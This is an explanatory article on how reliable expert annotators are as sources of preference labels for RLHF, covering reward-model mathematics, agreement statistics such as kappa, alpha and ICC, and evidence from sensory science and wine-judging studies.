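# Judge reliability and the limits of expert preference labels for AI alignment

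## Preference labels, reward models and measures of reliability

Judge reliability is the extent to which people who rate or compare things agree with their own earlier verdicts and with each other's. Researchers have studied it for more than a century, in exam marking, wine tasting, music competitions and the review of scientific papers. It now matters to artificial intelligence (AI) because developers train language models partly on human verdicts. They show a person two answers to the same question, record which one the person prefers, and use thousands of these preferences to train the model to produce more answers of the preferred kind. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is one of the main techniques of AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend.

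Developers often pay specialists to judge answers to questions about drug doses, contracts or physics. But experts in many fields often contradict themselves when they judge the same item twice. Most of the tools for measuring how far developers can rely on these labels are older than language models.

### From two answers to a trained model

A preference label records which of two AI answers a person judged better. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes four steps from labels to a finished model. People rank a model's outputs by some criterion. The developer combines the rankings when several people judged the same output. A reward model learns from the resulting rankings to score any output. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

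Most companies keep the details of their labelling private. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, is a rare exception that includes about 40,000 labelled pairs and describes the method. Each annotator (a person paid to label) read a conversation and two candidate replies from different models, then chose a step on a scale from −3, "Response 1 is much better", to +3, "Response 2 is much better". The scale had no middle step, but annotators could reject both replies as invalid. They also wrote a sentence or two of justification, and could search the internet but not use a language model. Three to five people judged each pair independently, and the team averaged the three verdicts that were closest together and rounded the result. If the result was zero, the team recorded a tie and left the pair out of training.

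Much of that detail usually disappears before training. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that almost everyone reduces graded comparisons to two categories, chosen and rejected.

The reward model takes a question and an answer and returns one number. Wang and colleagues built theirs from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an existing language model, by adding a layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a score. No annotator ever says what score an answer deserves, so the developer needs some rule that connects scores to comparisons. The usual rule comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If answers A and B have the scores rA and rB, then

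P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

A has a 50% chance of winning if the scores are equal, 73% if it leads by one point, 88% if it leads by two, and 95% if it leads by three.

Training starts from scores that are more or less arbitrary and improves them by reducing a penalty, the loss. For a single label the loss is

loss = −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer) = log(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

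The loss is small when the reward model gave the annotator's verdict a high probability, and large when it gave that verdict a low one. If the model scores one answer three points above the other, the loss is about 0.05 when the annotator also chose that answer and about 3.05 when the annotator chose the other. The training algorithm averages the loss over many labels and changes the model's weights in small steps to reduce that average. Each label pushes the gap between the two scores in the direction of the annotator's verdict, with a strength of 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gave that verdict. A label that confirms what the model already predicts therefore has little effect, while a careless slip on an easy pair has a large effect in the wrong direction.

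*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, points out that this procedure is logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting two-way outcomes, applied to score differences. Because the formula uses only differences, adding ten points to the score of every answer to a given question would not change any predicted probability. So a medical answer that scores 6 is not necessarily better than a legal answer that scores 4. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

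The formula also turns disagreement between judges into a smaller gap between scores. Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers and 71 prefer A. The loss on those labels is lowest when A's score is higher than B's by log(0.71/0.29), or about 0.9 points. That gap is the same whether the other 29 people were tired, misread the question, or had a good reason to prefer B that the majority missed. A narrow gap can therefore mean that two answers are nearly equal in quality, or that they are very different and the judges are unreliable.

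In the last step the language model writes answers to a large set of questions, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more probable. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual objective, which has two parts:

objective = average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities for its answers have moved from the old model's, and β sets the weight given to it. Developers include this penalty because a reward model is trustworthy only for answers that resemble those in its labels. Without it, training can drift towards strange text that happens to score well. The whole procedure can change a model's performance substantially. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct against one of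 their reward models, its score on Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult user questions, rose from 62.4 to 87.0.

### Why developers pay specialists

A program can check some answers without a human judge, for example by verifying a sum or running code against tests, and developers use such checks as rewards wherever they can. According to Lambert, preferences are for cases with no right answer, such as which of two poems is better.

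Medicine, law and much of science and software fit neither description well. A discharge summary can be plainly wrong, but no program can certify that it is right, and an untrained reader may notice only that it is fluent. Coyne concludes that when annotators supply evidence about a matter of fact, developers should choose them for what they know. Wang and colleagues did this for the harder parts of their dataset, requiring a relevant degree for science questions and work experience as a software engineer for code. They also considered having language models act as specialists, but knew of no evidence on how well this works and noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists.

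That hiring has since become an industry. Mercor, a San Francisco start-up, places doctors, lawyers and social workers in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Bloomberg Law, *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job*, 2026). By August 2026 it was paying 30,000 contractors more than US$4 million a day (The Star, *The work of helping AI destroy work*, 2026). Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers (PYMNTS, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, 2026). Only some of this money pays for preference labels. Besides evaluating answers, experts review AI-generated work and demonstrate how a professional approaches a problem (Malone, *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, 2026).

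Experts' rates make reliability expensive to check. If a lawyer who charges $400 an hour spends fifteen minutes on a comparison, the label costs $100, and having four colleagues judge the same pair costs another $400. This makes it tempting to buy one label per pair and rely on the lawyer's credentials instead of measuring agreement.

### Consistency, agreement and validity

Three properties are called reliability or confused with it: consistency, agreement and validity. Consistency is how closely a judge's repeated judgments of the same item match. A developer can test it with blind repeats, in which a judge unknowingly judges the same item again. Agreement is how closely different judges match on the same item. Validity is whether a judgment measures what it is meant to measure.

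Poor consistency limits validity. Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better, and that a judge who labels the same pairs twice reverses the verdict on 20% of them. One of the two verdicts on each reversed pair must be wrong, so the judge's average accuracy over the two rounds cannot exceed 90%, even if every other verdict was right. For numerical ratings, the limit follows from a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. If the errors are random, the correlation between a rating and true quality cannot exceed the square root of the correlation between repeated ratings. If a judge's repeated scores correlate at 0.50, their correlation with true quality can be at most 0.71.

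The ceiling does not show how far below it a judge may fall. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" when the developer wanted something else. Such a person can score very well on blind repeats because the preferences are real and stable, even though they are about the wrong thing.

Agreement between judges has the same weakness. If two judges agree on 71% of pairs, one of them is right and the other wrong on the remaining 29%. On the 71%, they may both be right or both be wrong without changing the agreement figure, so their average accuracy could be anywhere from 14.5% to 85.5%. Any hope that trained people do better than the bottom of that range has to be based on their training and the task, not on the agreement figure.

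NVIDIA's data seem to show that annotators can agree with one another even when their labels are a poor guide to correctness. Annotators of the code pairs agreed slightly more than annotators of any other subject. Yet when Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on the code labels alone, it picked the correct program in only 54.8% of the coding pairs in JudgeBench, where guessing would give 50%. The coding part of JudgeBench is small, so this figure is imprecise. They attribute the result to their guidelines, which asked annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, whereas JudgeBench counts only correctness. If they are right, the labels are a fair measure of how readable code is but a poor measure of whether it works.

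Often nobody has written down which of these the labels should measure. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) observes that developers tend not to specify criteria when the annotators are domain experts, and rely on the reward model to learn them from the verdicts.

Coyne argues that a developer should expect high agreement when annotators report on facts or apply the developer's own standards, but not when they represent a varied population. Expert labels tend to mix both kinds of judgment. Disagreement among cardiologists about a dose suggests a problem with the label or the question, but if they disagree about how gently to break bad news, they may just have different, defensible preferences.

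### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

The plainest statistic is percent agreement, the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. Its drawback is that judges who paid no attention at all would still agree some of the time. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which two judges would agree if each gave each label as often as they do now but chose without regard to the item. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means the judges agree less often than chance would predict.

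The correction can be severe. Here are two sets of 200 pairs, each with 71% agreement:

| | Judges choose each option half the time | Judges choose option X 77% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose X | 71 | 125 |
| Both choose Y | 71 | 17 |
| Judges split | 58 | 58 |
| Observed agreement | 71% | 71% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 64.6% |
| Kappa | 0.42 | 0.18 |

In the balanced case, chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and kappa is 0.21/0.50 = 0.42. In the lopsided case, chance agreement is 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.646, and kappa is 0.064/0.354 = 0.18. Kappa is lower in the lopsided case because the judges agree less often on Y. When one judge chooses Y, the other chooses it too only 37% of the time, compared with 71% in the balanced case (see the row for Y).

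The same verdicts can give different kappas depending on how they are coded. If a developer randomises which answer appears on the left, judges will choose left and right about equally often. Suppose two judges agree on 71% of comparisons, which gives a kappa of 0.42. Now recode their verdicts as "longer answer" and "shorter answer", and suppose each judge chose the longer one 77% of the time. Kappa falls to 0.18, although the verdicts are the same, because agreement that comes from a shared preference for length is now counted as chance agreement. Whether that is fair depends on whether length is a good reason to prefer an answer, which can't be determined from an agreement statistic. Kappa is hard to interpret unless it is reported with the percent agreement and how often the judges chose each option.

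Ordinary kappa counts every mismatch equally. On a graded scale that is too crude, since "slightly better" against "better" is a smaller quarrel than "much better" against "much worse". Weighted kappa gives each mismatch a cost that grows with its size:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed cost) / (average cost expected by chance)

The common quadratic version squares the distance between two ratings. On NVIDIA's scale, if distances are taken from the printed numbers, a disagreement between −3 and +3 counts as 36 and one between +2 and +3 counts as 1. A drawback is that −1 against +1, where the judges disagree about which answer won, counts as much as +1 against +3, where they disagree only about the margin.

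Wang and colleagues report a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.89, a very high figure that they attribute partly to filtering. Before computing it, they discarded outlying verdicts and dropped every pair on which the three closest verdicts still differed by more than 2 points. Such filtering can raise kappa a great deal. If three people chose among the six steps of the scale by rolling a die, the rule about differences would reject 156 of the 216 possible combinations, and the remaining 60 would have a weighted kappa of about 0.8. NVIDIA's annotators did not choose at random, and discarding nearly three quarters of the data would be an obvious warning sign. But a kappa computed from filtered data measures agreement among the labels that remain, and is only weak evidence of how reliable the annotators are.

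Cohen's kappa is for two judges who have labelled the same items. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to several judges per item. Labelling projects rarely have even that much order: more than 6,400 people worked on NVIDIA's dataset, with three to five on each pair, so any two of them may have had few pairs in common. Krippendorff's alpha, from the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, copes with any number of judges, with missing labels, and with categories, ranks or numerical scores:

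alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average distance between labels that different judges gave to the same item. Expected disagreement is the average distance between labels drawn from the whole pool, regardless of item. The analyst chooses a distance measure that suits the scale. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement.

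### Level, pattern and occasion noise

These statistics show how much judges disagree and leave open why. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in their book *Noise* (2021), separate the unwanted variation in judgments into components. Level noise is variation in general leniency or severity, as when one examiner marks everybody low. Pattern noise comes from a judge's stable reactions to particular items: one physician reviewer may be hard on any answer that omits a differential diagnosis and easy on everything else. Occasion noise is variation within one judge from time to time, through mood, fatigue or whatever the judge happened to see just before. A single rating is then a sum:

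rating = quality of the item + judge's leniency + judge's reaction to this item + effect of the occasion

Errors that all judges share, such as a tendency to favor confident prose, do not show up as disagreement and are not on this list. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call them bias and treat them separately.

In one study, 208 US federal judges set sentences for the same 16 hypothetical cases. The average prison term was 7 years. Level noise and pattern noise each had a standard deviation of 2.4 years. Each judge saw each case only once, so the pattern figure includes any occasion noise. Separating the two would require judges to sentence the same cases again without knowing they were repeats.

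The intraclass correlation (ICC), the usual statistic for numerical ratings, is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. If the variances are 4 for item quality, 1 for level noise (differences in judges' leniency), 2 for pattern noise and 1 for occasion noise, the ICC for a single rating is 4/8, or 0.50. Statisticians also use a version that leaves out leniency, which here gives 4/7, or 0.57. They call it the "consistency" ICC, which is a confusing name because it compares different judges, not one judge's repeated ratings. If one of these judges rated everything twice, the two sets of scores would correlate at 6/7, or 0.86, because the judge's personal reactions to particular items would recur along with the effect of real quality. Judges on a panel can therefore repeat their own ratings closely on blind repeats while agreeing only moderately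 with each other.

The ICC also depends on the items. The same judges will have a higher ICC on a mix of very good and very bad answers than on answers that are all fairly good, because the real differences in quality, which form the numerator, are larger. A developer who compares two strong models usually has answers that are all fairly good, so a high ICC is harder to reach.

One advantage of preference labels is that they cancel a judge's constant leniency or severity. When the same judge compares A with B, constant leniency raises both scores equally and disappears in the subtraction, just as a constant added to every score cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. A severe judge and a generous one can therefore give identical labels. A passing mood also cancels if it lifts both answers by the same amount. In the example above, removing level noise raises the reliability of the judgment from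 0.50 to 0.57, a useful but modest gain. But the reviewer who punishes a missing differential diagnosis will still punish it when comparing two answers, and a lapse of attention while reading only one of them can still change which answer the reviewer prefers.

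## Deciding what to ask experts

If a developer asks two physicians which of two answers is "better", each has to decide how much a missing differential diagnosis matters compared with, for example, clear writing. They may weigh these differently and give conflicting labels, even if they agree about everything in both answers. Some pattern noise therefore comes from the question, and a developer can remove part of it before hiring anyone. Food and drink companies have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because they need to know both what a product tastes like and whether people will want it.

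### Describing and liking

Sensory scientists, who study how people perceive products through the senses, use two kinds of judge. Members of a trained panel describe the product, for example by rating how bitter or smoky a wine is, using terms and scales they have practised together. Consumers report whether they like it. Lawless (2013), in *Quantitative Sensory Analysis*, calls it the "central dogma" of the field that a test must fit its purpose. Lawless concludes that testers should not ask a trained panel whether it likes the product, and should be very careful about asking consumers to rate an attribute such as astringency. The Society of Sensory Professionals' *Recommendations for Publications Containing Sensory Data* (2018) also rule out using trained panelists to measure liking.

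Descriptive panels are poorly suited to measuring liking, partly because they are small. They usually have between 4 and 18 members, chosen for their ability, while a consumer test usually has 100 or more people who buy that kind of product. A dozen unusually sensitive tasters cannot represent a market. Ares and Varela, in *Trained vs. consumer panels for analytical testing*, point out that trained assessors also learn to leave their own preferences out, so any liking they report may no longer resemble an ordinary drinker's. According to the trade magazine Perfumer & Flavorist, the fragrance company Quest barred its panel of 20 from liking tests partly because the panel needed a clear and unambiguous task. Consumers, in turn, are poorly suited to describing products because they have never learned a shared vocabulary. Panel leaders often have to teach astringency with samples, and someone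 who has not had that lesson may mean something else by the word.

Ares and Varela cite a study of olive oil in which most consumers' liking did not match experts' quality ratings. In that study, fusty, musty and rancid flavours, which experts consider defects, made consumers like an oil more. A producer would have needed to ask customers to find out what they enjoy, and experts to avoid the risk of shipping spoiled oil.

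The part of the rule that says consumers should not describe products has weakened. Ares and Varela review studies in which consumers' attribute ratings, averaged over many people, distinguished products much as a trained panel's did, although individuals varied widely. They also report that trained assessors outperform consumers mainly on the kinds of product they were trained on. But they describe a wide consensus that trained assessors cannot report liking on behalf of everyone else. Researchers do not always follow this consensus. *Review on characteristics of trained sensory panels in food science*, which covers 179 trained panels, found liking tests in 15% of the papers.

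### Three kinds of judge, the same wines

Hopfer and Heymann (2014), in *Judging wine quality*, gave the same 27 Californian Cabernet Sauvignons to wine experts, a trained panel and consumers. The wines came from a California State Fair competition and included the top scorer, a middle scorer and the bottom scorer from each of nine regions. According to *How Useful Is a Wine Expert's Opinion?*, a Wines Vines Analytics report of a talk by Heymann, 15 trained panelists described the wines, and 174 consumers and 28 experts rated them for liking and quality.

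Liking and perceived quality were closely correlated among both experts and consumers, so people asked to rate "quality" seem to largely report what they like. The experts were better at putting quality into words, but they too mixed description with personal taste when they explained what makes a wine good. Every wine got high quality ratings from some consumers and low ones from others. The consumers fell into four groups with different preferences. According to *Sensory characterisation and consumer preference segmentation*, a later wine study that discusses this result, age, gender, income and wine expertise did not explain who belonged to which group. Some consumers' ratings did not correlate with the competition's scores.

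The experts did not match the competition judges very well either. Hopfer, Nelson and colleagues (2015), in *Correlating Wine Quality Indicators to Chemical and Sensory Measurements*, found a correlation of 0.41 between the two groups' scores for these wines, so one set of scores accounts for about 17% of the variance in the other. The trained panel had found 21 attributes on which the wines differed, but none correlated significantly with the competition points. The experts' scores correlated with a few of them, falling as a soy-sauce aroma grew stronger (−0.55) and rising with red fruit (0.45).

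Hopfer and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the judges may have been rewarding different things, since the competition's organisers had told them to rank wines by their own criteria and had not tried to align them. The second is that high quality may depend on how several attributes combine, which no single correlation would reveal. They also suggest that experts share an idea of a bad wine (spoiled, oxidised, unbalanced) but differ over what makes a very good one. If experts judging AI answers are similar, a developer should expect them to agree more about errors than about what makes an answer excellent.

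Different judges can agree more closely when they are asked a narrower question. In *Basic In-Mouth Attribute Evaluation*, a trained panel and a group of wine experts rated the astringency of the same red wines very similarly. The study used few wines and tasters, and the test was easy because the researchers had picked wines that differed widely in astringency.

### What "better" contains

Suppose a patient who takes a blood thinner asks a chatbot whether to stop it before having a tooth removed, and a cardiologist compares two answers. The comparison involves a question of fact (whether the advice matches current guidelines) and one of craft (whether a competent clinician would first have asked about kidney function and other drugs). Length and warmth are matters of taste, and how hard to press a patient who would rather not see a doctor is partly a matter of values.

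The cardiologist's training is directly relevant to questions of fact and craft. It is little help in judging how long an answer patients like to read, which the cardiologist has to guess much as a wine expert guesses what shoppers enjoy. If the product is built for cardiologists, their tastes count because they are also its consumers, but the developer needs a sample of them, not just one or two distinguished names.

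A single overall verdict hides how experts judged each quality and how much weight they gave it. Say two cardiologists agree that answer A is 2 points more accurate and answer B is 3 points clearer. The first gives accuracy 70% of the weight and clarity 30%, which puts A ahead by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5. The second weights the two equally, which puts B ahead by 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. They give opposite labels even though they scored the answers identically. A reward model trained only on these labels would learn that A and B are about equally good. If the cardiologists had been asked about accuracy and clarity separately, both would have chosen A for accuracy and B for clarity.

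Coyne recommends splitting labels by quality, with separate judges and instructions for each quality that can be separated. On this view, "helpfulness" combines at least four qualities: correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Splitting them costs more, and somebody still has to decide how much each quality counts when the developer combines them into one reward. Coyne replies that any single reward already contains such a weighting, whether or not anyone chose it. That seems right, and making the weighting explicit lets people argue about it.

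### Extension, evidence and authority

What should a developer do when a judge's verdict looks wrong? Coyne's answer depends on which of three roles the label plays.

In the role of extension, the judge stands in for the developer, who has a view about what answers should be like but no time to apply it to thousands of cases. The developer can overrule any label they disagree with. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project worked largely like this. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened out applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This role suits people who can learn the developer's standards and reproduce them.

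A label can also be evidence about something the developer does not know, in which case an unexpected verdict is a reason for the developer to reconsider. People judging whether a dose is safe should know about dosing. To learn whether a joke would offend people in a particular community, the developer should ask a representative sample of that community or people who know it unusually well.

When a judge has authority, the verdict counts because of who the judge is, and the developer accepts it without treating it as proof of anything. Coyne compares such judges to a "mini-legislature". They must be a random or representative group, and the developer must have agreed to be bound by their decisions. A lone annotator has no such authority, and Coyne's account gives a cardiologist no more of it than anyone else. Coyne's example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential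 election or decline to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but whether the model should decline to answer is a political choice on which the public ought to have a say.

The wording of a question can push judges towards one role or another. "Which best fits company policy?" asks for extension. "Given what you know, is this true?" asks for evidence about a fact, and "Would most people find this offensive?" asks for evidence about a community. Judges told to choose the more helpful, truthful and harmless answer have to guess which role to take. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why agreement in preference data is so often low.

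For most purposes, a $400-an-hour specialist is worth the money only as a source of evidence. Annotators who apply a style guide need to have studied it, and a law degree adds little. A developer can also waste specialists' knowledge through bad quality control, such as hiring physicians for what they know and then dropping those who disagree with an answer key written by its own engineers. The remaining labels then extend the engineers' judgments rather than provide evidence of what physicians know. Dropping physicians who disagree with the key makes sense if other physicians wrote it.

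Professional standards are harder to classify, because whether an answer meets the standard of care falls somewhere between scientific fact and a cardiologist's personal taste. It is probably best to treat the cardiologist's judgment as evidence about what the profession accepts. This is a reason to hire ordinary practitioners from different hospitals and countries, since a single eminent specialist may hold unusual views.

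### Checklists, and the people who write them

The narrowest way to ask for evidence is with a list of specific criteria, each of which an answer passes or fails. *MKA*, a Google DeepMind benchmark (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, November 2026), shows how much agreement this can produce. It has 200 professional tasks from 83 occupations, such as reading building plans or radiographs and writing a report on them. For each task, a professional with at least five years' experience spent between 3 and 8 hours assembling the files, solving the problem and writing a grading rubric. A second expert in the same job reviewed the task. The rubrics contain 14,284 criteria, about 71 per task, each weighted from 1 to 5.

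To measure agreement, Singh and colleagues had three experts independently grade one AI-produced piece of work for each of 50 tasks, without knowing which model had made it. Any two experts gave the same verdict on a criterion 99.8% of the time, and all three agreed on 99.7% of criteria (kappa = 0.996). By comparison, experts who chose between whole pieces of work in GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, agreed 71% of the time.

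That contrast is largely due to how the MKA criteria are written. Each one states the expected value, the tolerance or the required feature, so the graders checked a document against an answer that someone else had already worked out. Their agreement shows that the criteria are clear, but not that three experts would have reached the same answer or written the same list on their own. The study also left out criteria with weights of 1 or 2, which make up nearly half of the benchmark, and dropped redundant passes on high-scoring work. Removing easy passes probably lowered agreement, if it had any effect, but the agreement figure may not hold for the low-weight criteria.

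One objection is that a checklist covers only what its author could foresee and make checkable. A legal memo may contain every required element and still bury the one point the client needed. Ares and Varela describe a version of this problem in coffee. Two espressos made from the same beans can differ in foam, and a drinker may find one of them far too bitter. A panel highly trained to separate bitterness from texture may rate the two equally bitter. Each rating would be accurate, but the company would still not learn why customers dislike one of them.

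A checklist also moves some of the judgment to an earlier stage, when the criteria are written and weighted. Under MKA's scoring rule, a piece of work's score is the total weight of the criteria it passes divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Suppose a rubric has two criteria, a correct valuation and a clear summary of the risks. Report A passes only the first and report B only the second. If the weights are 5 and 2, A scores 71% and B 29%. If the weights are 2 and 5, the scores are reversed, even though the graders' verdicts are the same. Experts may still disagree about which report is better, and a direct comparison would have exposed that disagreement. But with a checklist, one rubric author and a reviewer decide the weights, so an agreement statistic computed from the graders cannot detect it. A developer who relies on checklists should therefore have two experts independently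 write and weight some of them, and compare the results.

### Standards that experts cannot easily write down

MKA's criteria are specific to one task. Developers would prefer general criteria that experts could write once and apply everywhere, but some evidence suggests that these capture expert judgment poorly. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts, three in language technology and six from the IT industry, who had scored patent-based business proposals on six dimensions: technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, market size, competitive advantage, and whether the proposal met a real need. The experts later filled in a questionnaire about their backgrounds, the criteria they used for each dimension, and why they scored some examples as they did.

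Lin and colleagues then tried to make a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, reproduce each expert's scores. They used model editing, which changes a small part of a model's weights to insert particular information. With only the expert's background inserted, the model matched between 20% and 39% of an expert's scores exactly. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered that figure for seven of the nine experts, left it unchanged for one and raised it for one. It fell by about 3 percentage points on average and by 13 at most. Also adding the experts' reasoning about examples brought the average drop to about 5 points.

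Lin and colleagues suspect that much of the experts' judgment is tacit, meaning that they can exercise it but cannot fully describe it. They also mention that the experts wrote their criteria after scoring, so the criteria may be rationalisations.

The evidence is limited. There were 438 test proposals, or about 49 per expert, so a drop of two or three points may reflect only one or two scores. If the criteria had made no difference, a split at least as lopsided as seven to one would still occur about 7% of the time. The team tried one editing method on one small model, which may be bad at using long instructions. Giving the written criteria to another human expert would be a more informative test.

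Exact-match accuracy is also a strict measure. A model that always scored one point above the expert would get 0%, even though it would rank every pair of proposals as the expert did, and a preference label records only the ranking. A similar offset may explain the results on the hardest dimensions. Accuracy averaged 36% for technical validity but only 6% for need and 4% for innovativeness, both worse than random guessing on a ten-point scale. This looks more like scoring that is consistently too generous or too harsh than scoring unrelated to the expert's standards.

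Lin and colleagues attribute the gap between dimensions to how much a judge can rely on the proposal's text and how much the judgment depends on outside knowledge or values. This explanation fits innovativeness well enough but fits market size badly, since accuracy there was 34% and they had listed market size among the dimensions that often require outside knowledge.

Even so, the result is a reason not to replace experts' verdicts with their own account of how they judge. Collecting both is safer. Experts can write down their criteria before they start labelling, and the developer can then check whether a second expert who follows those criteria reaches the same verdicts on new pairs.

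### Comparison, rating or checklist

In tasting research, Lawless reports that people generally detect smaller differences when the tester names the attribute ("which is sweeter?") than when the tester asks only which sample is different, provided that they understand the attribute and can easily recognise it. This finding may not carry over exactly to long written answers, but it suggests that "Which answer describes the drug's risks more accurately?" is likely to be a more sensitive question than "Which answer is better?" if the answers differ in how they describe those risks.

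Tasters in these difference tests usually have to guess if they cannot tell which sample is the odd one out. This does no harm, because the tester knows the answer and can compare the results with the rate expected from guessing. In preference labelling, nobody knows the right answer, and nobody can tell a guess from a considered judgment in the data. Experts should probably be able to answer that they cannot tell, or that the question is outside their field.

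Rating is harder for judges than comparing, because a "4" means little unless everyone has seen examples of a 4. Ares and Varela advise against intensity scales for untrained people and prefer ranking or checklists. Checklists suit points that someone can settle in advance.

The table applies these findings to AI answers. The choice of judges mostly follows Coyne's three roles, and the formats are inferences from the tasting research and MKA.

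| Kind of question | Example | Who should judge | Response format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact | Is the stated dose within the recommended range? | Specialists | Checklist, with the source for each criterion |
| Professional craft | Which answer gives the sounder treatment plan? | Several practising specialists | Comparison on that one quality, with a written reason |
| Degree of a defined attribute | How completely does the answer cover the risks? | Specialists who have trained on shared examples | Rating, with a reference answer for each level |
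| Developer's house style | Which answer fits the style guide better? | People trained on the guide and tested against the developer's own labels | Comparison or checklist |
| Users' taste | Which answer would you rather receive? | A large sample of intended users | Comparison |
| Community standards | Would most people here find this offensive? | A representative sample of the community | Rating, keeping the full spread of responses |
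| Contested values | Should the model take a side on this question? | A randomly chosen, representative group | Comparison of policies, decided by a vote |

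## Testing whether experts repeat their own judgments

Once a developer knows what to ask, the next step is to check whether each expert answers the same way twice. Blind repeats can test this without an answer key or a second expert. Wine competitions provide some of the best data because a steward can pour three glasses from one bottle without the judges knowing they are the same wine.

### One bottle, three glasses

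*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) reports such tests at the California State Fair each year from 2005 to 2008. Between 65 and 70 judges took part each year, in panels of four. Each panel tasted a flight (a batch served in one sitting) of 30 wines, which included three glasses of the same wine from the same bottle. These conditions were about as favourable to consistency as a competition allows, because the three glasses did not come from different bottles and the judges' health and mood cannot have changed much within one flight.

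Only about 10% of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal group. Another 10% at least once gave the same wine scores ranging from Bronze to Gold or wider. The typical error (the standard deviation of a judge's repeated scores for one wine) was 3.6 points on a scale that in practice ran from 80 to 100. With that error, the highest and lowest of three scores will differ by about 6 points on average.

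Judges gave all three glasses the same score 18% of the time, mostly when they rejected the wine. Hodgson concludes that judges are more consistent about what they dislike than about what they like, which fits the suggestion by Hopfer and colleagues that experts share an idea of a bad wine. The scale probably also makes rejections more consistent, because rejected wines all get the bottom score, however bad they are, while a wine that deserves a medal can get any of several scores.

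One judge in Hodgson's data tasted four wines three times each:

| Wine | Scores | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84, 84, 80 | 82.7 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 80, 90, 96 | 88.7 | 65.3 |
| 3 | 80, 80, 80 | 80.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 88, 90, 96 | 91.3 | 17.3 |

The variance for each wine is the sum of the squared distances from its mean, divided by 2. The four variances average 22.0, so the judge's pooled standard deviation is the square root of 22.0, or 4.7 points.

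That is higher than the typical 3.6, but nearly three quarters of the total comes from wine 2. If the errors are normally distributed, twelve tastings like these are compatible with a true error between about 3.2 and 9.0 points, so this judge may be at least as consistent as the average colleague. A competition needs many more repeats before it can rank individual judges, and Hodgson found that a judge's result in one year poorly predicted their result in the next.

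### What a rating error does to a preference

A rating error changes a preference label only if it reverses the order of the two items, which is more likely for some pairs than for others. The same judge's scores for wine 4 are all higher than those for wine 3, so the judge would always have preferred wine 4. But if each score for wine 4 is paired with each score for wine 2, the wine 4 score is higher in four pairs, lower in three and equal in two, even though wine 4's average is nearly 3 points higher.

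Suppose a judge's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. The error in the difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of 3.6 × √2, or about 5.1 points. The chance of putting the better wine first is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below (true gap / 5.1), which is 78% for a gap of 4 points. The judge gives the same verdict on two occasions if both verdicts are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.78² + 0.22², or 66%, of the time.

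| True gap between the wines | Judge prefers the better wine | Judge gives the same verdict twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | – | 50% |
| 2 points | 65% | 55% |
| 4 points | 78% | 66% |
| 8 points | 94% | 89% |
| 12 points | 99% | 98% |

This assumes that the judge scores each wine separately. A judge who compares two wines, or two AI answers, side by side may well do better. Still, as the table shows, we can't learn much about a judge from a single repeat rate without a description of the pairs. The same person could repeat 98% of verdicts on easy pairs and 55% on close ones.

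### Wine judges and other professionals

Hodgson's result extends beyond one competition. *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters* (Gawel and Godden, 2008) reports on scores collected over 15 years from 571 wine professionals, three quarters of them winemakers, on a course run by the Australian Wine Research Institute. The tasters knew they were being tested, but not which wines in each large flight were duplicates. On a 20-point scale, the average correlation between a taster's two sets of scores was 0.45 for red wines and 0.35 for whites. About two thirds of the tasters had a statistically significant correlation for reds, and half did for whites.

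Most tasters were consistent by another measure, the size of the difference between their two scores. Both results can be true if many of the wines were close in quality, because small errors would then be enough to scramble their order.

Gawel and Godden suggest that tasters were more consistent with reds because they used the depth of colour as a cue. If so, some of the extra consistency came from sight rather than taste. Colour tends to go with flavour in reds, so the cue may be fair. But an annotator who always prefers the longer answer would also be highly consistent on blind repeats.

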